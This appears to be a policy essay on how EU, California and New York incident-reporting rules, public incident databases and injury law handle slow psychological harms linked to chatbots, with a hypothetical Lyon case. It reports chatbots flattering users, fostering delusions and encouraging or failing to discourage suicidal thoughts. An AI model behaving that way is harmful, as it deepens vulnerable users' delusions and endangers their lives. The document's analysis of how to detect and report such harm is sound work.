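The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what counts as serious harm to health. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the reporting duty for those models uses the same definition of a serious incident, so the guidance suggests how the definition might apply to chatbots. A psychological disease is serious if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Hospital admission is listed as a separate example of serious harm, so a user who never saw a doctor could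 in principle count. In practice it would be hard to show that such a user had a disease. Even Allan Brooks's therapist thought Brooks had not been clinically delusional.

The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 would fit this description, because the company decided that the model was misbehaving. A chatbot that has flattered its users since its release fits less well, although the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example.

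The system must also have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. The draft excludes harm due to "wrong, unexpected use". A company could argue that talking to a chatbot from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m., as Chad Nicholls did, is unexpected. A regulator could reply that OpenAI's researchers had foreseen very long sessions.

Article 55 is more promising. It requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and allows them to use a code of practice to show that they comply (Springlex, 2024). Providers have had to comply since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026.

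That code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is voluntary. It explicitly covers serious harm to mental health, which signatories must report within 15 days. A company only has to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. The 15 days start when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be after it learns of the harm. If a newspaper reports that a man became psychotic after using an unnamed chatbot, the company whose chatbot it was may not find out for months that its model was involved.

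Companies that sign the Code also agree to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media and incident databases. They must tell users and other people how to report incidents, so a partner could start the process. The company's report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025 that follows the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

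However, the reports may not reveal a pattern of harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. They also think the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious. Even conspicuous technical failures may fall outside the definition. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

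### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to the few companies developing the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as narrower than the EU's rules because they cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

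SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make biological weapons. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people delusions in separate conversations, that would not be a single incident of this kind, so the developer would not have to report it under SB 53.

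California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition arguably includes general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and must remind users every three hours to take a break if they know those users are minors. From July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.

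The SB 243 figure is a yearly total with no individual cases. It counts the operator's referrals, so it would rise if the chatbot became better at recognising suicidal users. Operators will not report a referral made in January 2026 to the state until July 2027, 18 months later. The figure would also omit a user who is deluded but not suicidal, such as one who calmly believes that he has awakened a digital god.

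New York also has a law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025. It requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but it doesn't require incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged companies to report AI incidents.

### One case under each rule

Suppose Marc, a surveyor in Lyon, comes to believe on 10 January that he and a general-purpose chatbot have discovered a new source of energy. He sleeps four hours a night, halves his working week and spends €9,000 on patent lawyers. His partner, Elise, notices in mid-March and argues with him about it. He stops believing it on 10 June, when an engineer shows him the error, and he never sees a doctor.

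Elise writes to the company on 1 September, and customer support sends her a standard reply. On 20 September another employee reads the exchange and realises that the model may have contributed to serious harm. The company reports the incident 15 days later, on 5 October.

| Rule | What it would take to require a report | Marc's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system | No report |
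| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious harm to mental health that the model probably helped to cause | Possibly a report, within 15 days of awareness |
| SB 53 | Catastrophe, certain security breaches or loss of control | No report |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No report |
| SB 243 | A referral to a crisis service | Nothing to count, as he never mentioned suicide |

(The last three rows assume that Marc lives in the state concerned.)

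Marc's short nights and shortened working week suggest that he could not function normally. But he has no diagnosis, he kept his job, and he had recovered before the company heard of him. A cautious company would report his case under Article 55, but one that preferred not to could probably defend its decision.

If the company does report it, the regulator learns of the harm 268 days after it began:

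onset to awareness (253 days) + awareness to report (15 days) = 268 days.

The Code limits only the last 15 days, about 6% of the total. If the company had reported on the day its employee understood the exchange, the regulator would still have waited more than eight months.

The outcome also depends on when a company becomes "aware", a term that neither Article 73 nor the Code's timetable defines. If the company became aware when Elise's message arrived on 1 September, the report was due by 16 September, four days before anyone there understood what she was describing. If a flag from detection software, like the software OpenAI already had in Brooks's case, counted as awareness, the company could have become aware as early as January.

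A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can discourage it from looking for incidents, because the less it monitors its logs or trains its support staff, the later the deadline starts. The Code partly counters this by requiring companies to search for incidents, but it leaves much of the method to them. A regulator could instead start the 15 days when a company receives information that would lead a reasonable reader to suspect serious harm. This would give the company a reason to read complaints properly, though it would also have to sort through many that turned out not to involve serious harm.

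### What public databases count

Companies' reports are mostly confidential, so researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's monitor, which dated Brooks's case to August instead of May. Both draw mainly on news stories. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read.

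Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps an incident must pass to get into an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognise that an AI system was involved. There must be a record, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If a harm had an even chance of passing each step, fewer than 2% of such harms would be included (0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%).

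Acute, dramatic events with articulate English-speaking victims tend to pass every step of incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues list slow, subtle and chronic harms among those least likely to be included. A case often fails at the first step, recognising the harm, because the user doesn't know he is deluded. It fails at the second step if his family never connects the delusion with the chatbot.

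The number of incidents in a database therefore depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded.

Exposure here means the number of occasions on which the harm could happen. If exposure tripled, the chance of harm on each occasion halved, and journalists covered twice as large a share of cases, the count would triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) even though the product had become safer.

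As an example, Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm from a chatbot that then encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Using a language model, they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests, and three were composite reports, which describe a general problem instead of one event. One composite report concerned OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

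| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, harms described in the entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| OECD monitor, without composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
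| Conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two composite reports account for nearly all of the 5,000-fold increase. Leaving them out would hide OpenAI's published evidence of a much larger problem, but adding their numbers to a list of individual cases makes it look as though the problem began when OpenAI published. It makes sense to keep them in a separate column.

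The OECD monitor can also split one person's case into several entries, because it groups articles about the same event in four-day windows and coverage can stretch over months, as it did for Brooks. It has no entries for slow harms that never make the news.

For the last row, Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and on its models' responses with data on how many Americans use chatbots. They estimated that conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. They also estimated that the share in which the chatbot responded badly fell from about 60% to 33%, but the number of bad responses still grew because there were more conversations. They give this conclusion medium confidence. When they allowed for rough errors in the inputs, their model gave a chance of about 59% that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had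 fallen.

Even that estimate may be too generous, because it applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, published in October 2025, to both years and to every company's chatbot. It uses OpenAI's test results in the same way. The estimated improvement is therefore mostly in ChatGPT, as measured by OpenAI. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two years is safer than trusting either year's total, because biases that stay the same cancel out. That is reasonable for many harms but would be risky for delusions. Publicity from August 2025 probably changed how many people reported them, and in any early comparison the later year's harms have had less time to surface. The researchers also say that some harms are too diffuse or private for individual reports, and that surveys and companies' own data have to cover them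 instead.

### The discovery rule in injury law

Courts have much longer experience than AI regulators with injuries that are noticed late. Lawsuits over injuries must be filed within a time limit, which is two years for most personal injury claims in California. The limit normally starts on the date of the injury. Under the discovery rule, it can instead start when the injured person discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the harm and its likely cause.

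Industrial disease is the classic example of harm noticed late. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the US Supreme Court allowed a railway fireman to sue after he had inhaled silica dust for about 30 years before his lung disease became apparent. No single day's dust had injured him, and if the time limit for suing had run from his early exposure, it would have expired before he knew he was ill. A user whose beliefs shifted over hundreds of conversations is in a similar position, because picking any one message as the injury would be arbitrary.

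California's version also covers people who know they are unwell but not why. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), a patient with complications after surgery suspected her surgeon and learned only later that a surgical stapler might have been at fault. The state's Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing the manufacturer need not start until a reasonable investigation would have revealed the product's role. That rule would suit someone like Jim, the British sign-maker, whose relatives saw that he was ill months before anyone suspected Grok.

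The rule helps people less if they ignore warnings. The same court decided in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988) that the time limit starts once a person suspects wrongdoing, or has information that would make a reasonable person suspect it. Suppose a man believes for three years that he has made a discovery, and sues a year after he recovers. The company could argue that a reasonable person would have become suspicious when his wife first called it a delusion. He could answer that his illness prevented him from taking her seriously, but a test based on a reasonable person doesn't account well for a condition that takes away insight. California pauses the limit for people who lacked the legal capacity to make decisions when their claim arose, but many deluded users who kept working and paying their bills would not qualify.

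Press coverage could also start the filing period. A former user who read about Brooks in August 2025 and recognised the pattern might have two years from that day to sue, even if he took another year to tell anyone. The best-known plaintiffs haven't needed the discovery rule, because they sued quickly. Brooks sued less than six months after his delusion ended.

The rule mainly burdens defendants. After six years, the employees who tested a model may have left, the company may no longer be able to run it, and the user may have deleted the conversations. The company also can't be sure when its liability for an old product has ended, which makes insurance harder to price. It may therefore keep everyone's conversations longer in case it has to defend itself, which would reduce users' privacy.

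Some legislatures have compromised by adding a final deadline that applies even if the person has not discovered the harm. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives people three years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims generally expire after ten years, or 25 if a physical or psychological injury was slow to appear. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so Marc would need a doctor to confirm, after his recovery, that he had been ill.

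Under the discovery rule in injury law, the time limit for suing starts when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably should have, which protects victims who could not have known earlier. A reporting deadline that runs from awareness starts when the company learns of the harm, so it protects a company that did not know earlier even if it could have.

### Proposals for reporting schemes

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report suspected side effects of medicines. The medicines regulator that runs it already accepts reports about software and AI used as medical devices, so the proposal would extend reporting to general-purpose chatbots. Patients and carers can report as well as doctors, without having to prove that the product caused the problem.

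Elise could have used such a scheme in mid-March, and a regulator would then have heard about Marc roughly two months after onset instead of nearly nine. But she would have had to know that the scheme existed and suspect the chatbot. Many relatives do neither, so a scheme would need publicity, which would itself increase the number of reports.

Drug regulators have a partial way round the lack of data on how many people use a product. They compare the kinds of complaint made about different products. If a is the number of reports about one chatbot that mention delusions and b is the number that don't, and c and d are the same counts for all other chatbots, the proportional reporting ratio is

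[a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)].

If 60 of 400 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions (15%), compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about its rivals (5%), the ratio of the two percentages would be 3, and the regulator would have reason to investigate. This comparison would miss a fault that all chatbots share, because the ratio would stay near 1. It could also give a false alarm if newspapers wrote about delusions mainly in connection with ChatGPT and the coverage prompted more such reports about it.

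The quality of the reports would depend partly on doctors. Au Yeung and colleagues propose adding a "technological history" to psychiatric assessments, a record of which products a patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether they have named the chatbot or believe it is sentient, and what happens when they stop. With the patient's consent, the doctor could also read some of the conversations. Appointments are already short, so a service might start with two or three questions and go further only when the answers suggest a problem.

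Reports from relatives are essential for detecting slow harms, but they are also the most prone to abuse and error. A man in a custody dispute could report his former wife as deluded, and parents could do the same to an adult son whose new religion they dislike. An honest relative may blame the chatbot for an illness that began before the person used it. These risks are a good reason not to act against a user, or even contact them, based on one report, but a weaker reason to refuse the report, since a regulator looking for a pattern across hundreds of reports can tolerate some false ones.

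Chat logs allow some checking of what people report. Journalists had already investigated events in some of the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, and their reporting matched the logs. The Human Line Project shared its logs only with people's consent and with identifying details removed. A reporting scheme could follow the same rules, but someone who still believes the chatbot is unlikely to consent to sharing their logs. In the meantime, a relative could describe what they have seen, such as sleepless nights or lost savings, without handing over private messages or the user's name. Asking about behaviour also avoids asking relatives to make a diagnosis.

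A report form should have separate boxes for when the harm began, when anyone first noticed it, when the user recognised it, and when the company first received information about it. The Code already requires a start date, so this would add little work. For Marc, the dates would be 10 January, mid-March, 10 June and 1 September, which would show that the longest delay was between Elise noticing the harm and the company hearing from her. The form should accept a range of dates for when the harm began and "not yet" for when the user recognised it.

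Late reports of harm can give a company reason to revise the risk assessment it made when it released a model. Under the Code, companies assess each model before release and must take serious incidents into account afterwards, which can lead to a full reassessment. They also update their reports on their most capable models every six months while those models are on the market, unless the model and its capabilities haven't changed. But the estimated harm from a slow-acting fault can be very different after a year even if the model is the same. A better rule for these harms would require reviews at set times, such as six, 12 and 24 months after release, including for retired models.

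Reviewing a retired model can still be useful because its successors often share its training methods, and some of its former users may still hold the beliefs it encouraged. But the original assessment may never have covered delusions. The Code names four risks that every company must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to covering delusions, but it is mainly about deliberate influence over large groups or important decisions. A regulator would have to require an assessment of gradual psychological harm before anyone could reopen it.

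Individual reports would be unworkable for harms that software detects. OpenAI estimates that roughly 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it had to report each case, it would file nearly one report every second, and many would be false alarms. The Code helps by letting companies combine similar incidents in one report, but regular totals would be more useful. Companies could publish, by month and model, how many users showed such signs for the first time and how many conversations they had, using definitions set by an outside body. These figures would supply the exposure data that Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate.

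A company has to scan private conversations even to produce totals. Au Yeung and colleagues also raise the possibility of secure logs that investigators could consult after a serious event, like a flight recorder, but warn that these would have to be weighed against confidentiality. The case for such logs is stronger when the user has died than when a user like Marc could show an investigator his own copy of the conversations.

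Uncertainty about cause affects every scheme. Marc might have had an undiagnosed illness, and even a complete log could not show what would have happened without the chatbot. The Code sensibly asks only for a reasonable suspicion and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a company facing dozens of lawsuits will worry that lawyers could use its suspicions against it, so it may read "reasonable likelihood" narrowly. Regulators could reduce that worry by barring these reports as evidence of fault. Plaintiffs would lose a useful document but could still demand the chat logs and internal records behind it.
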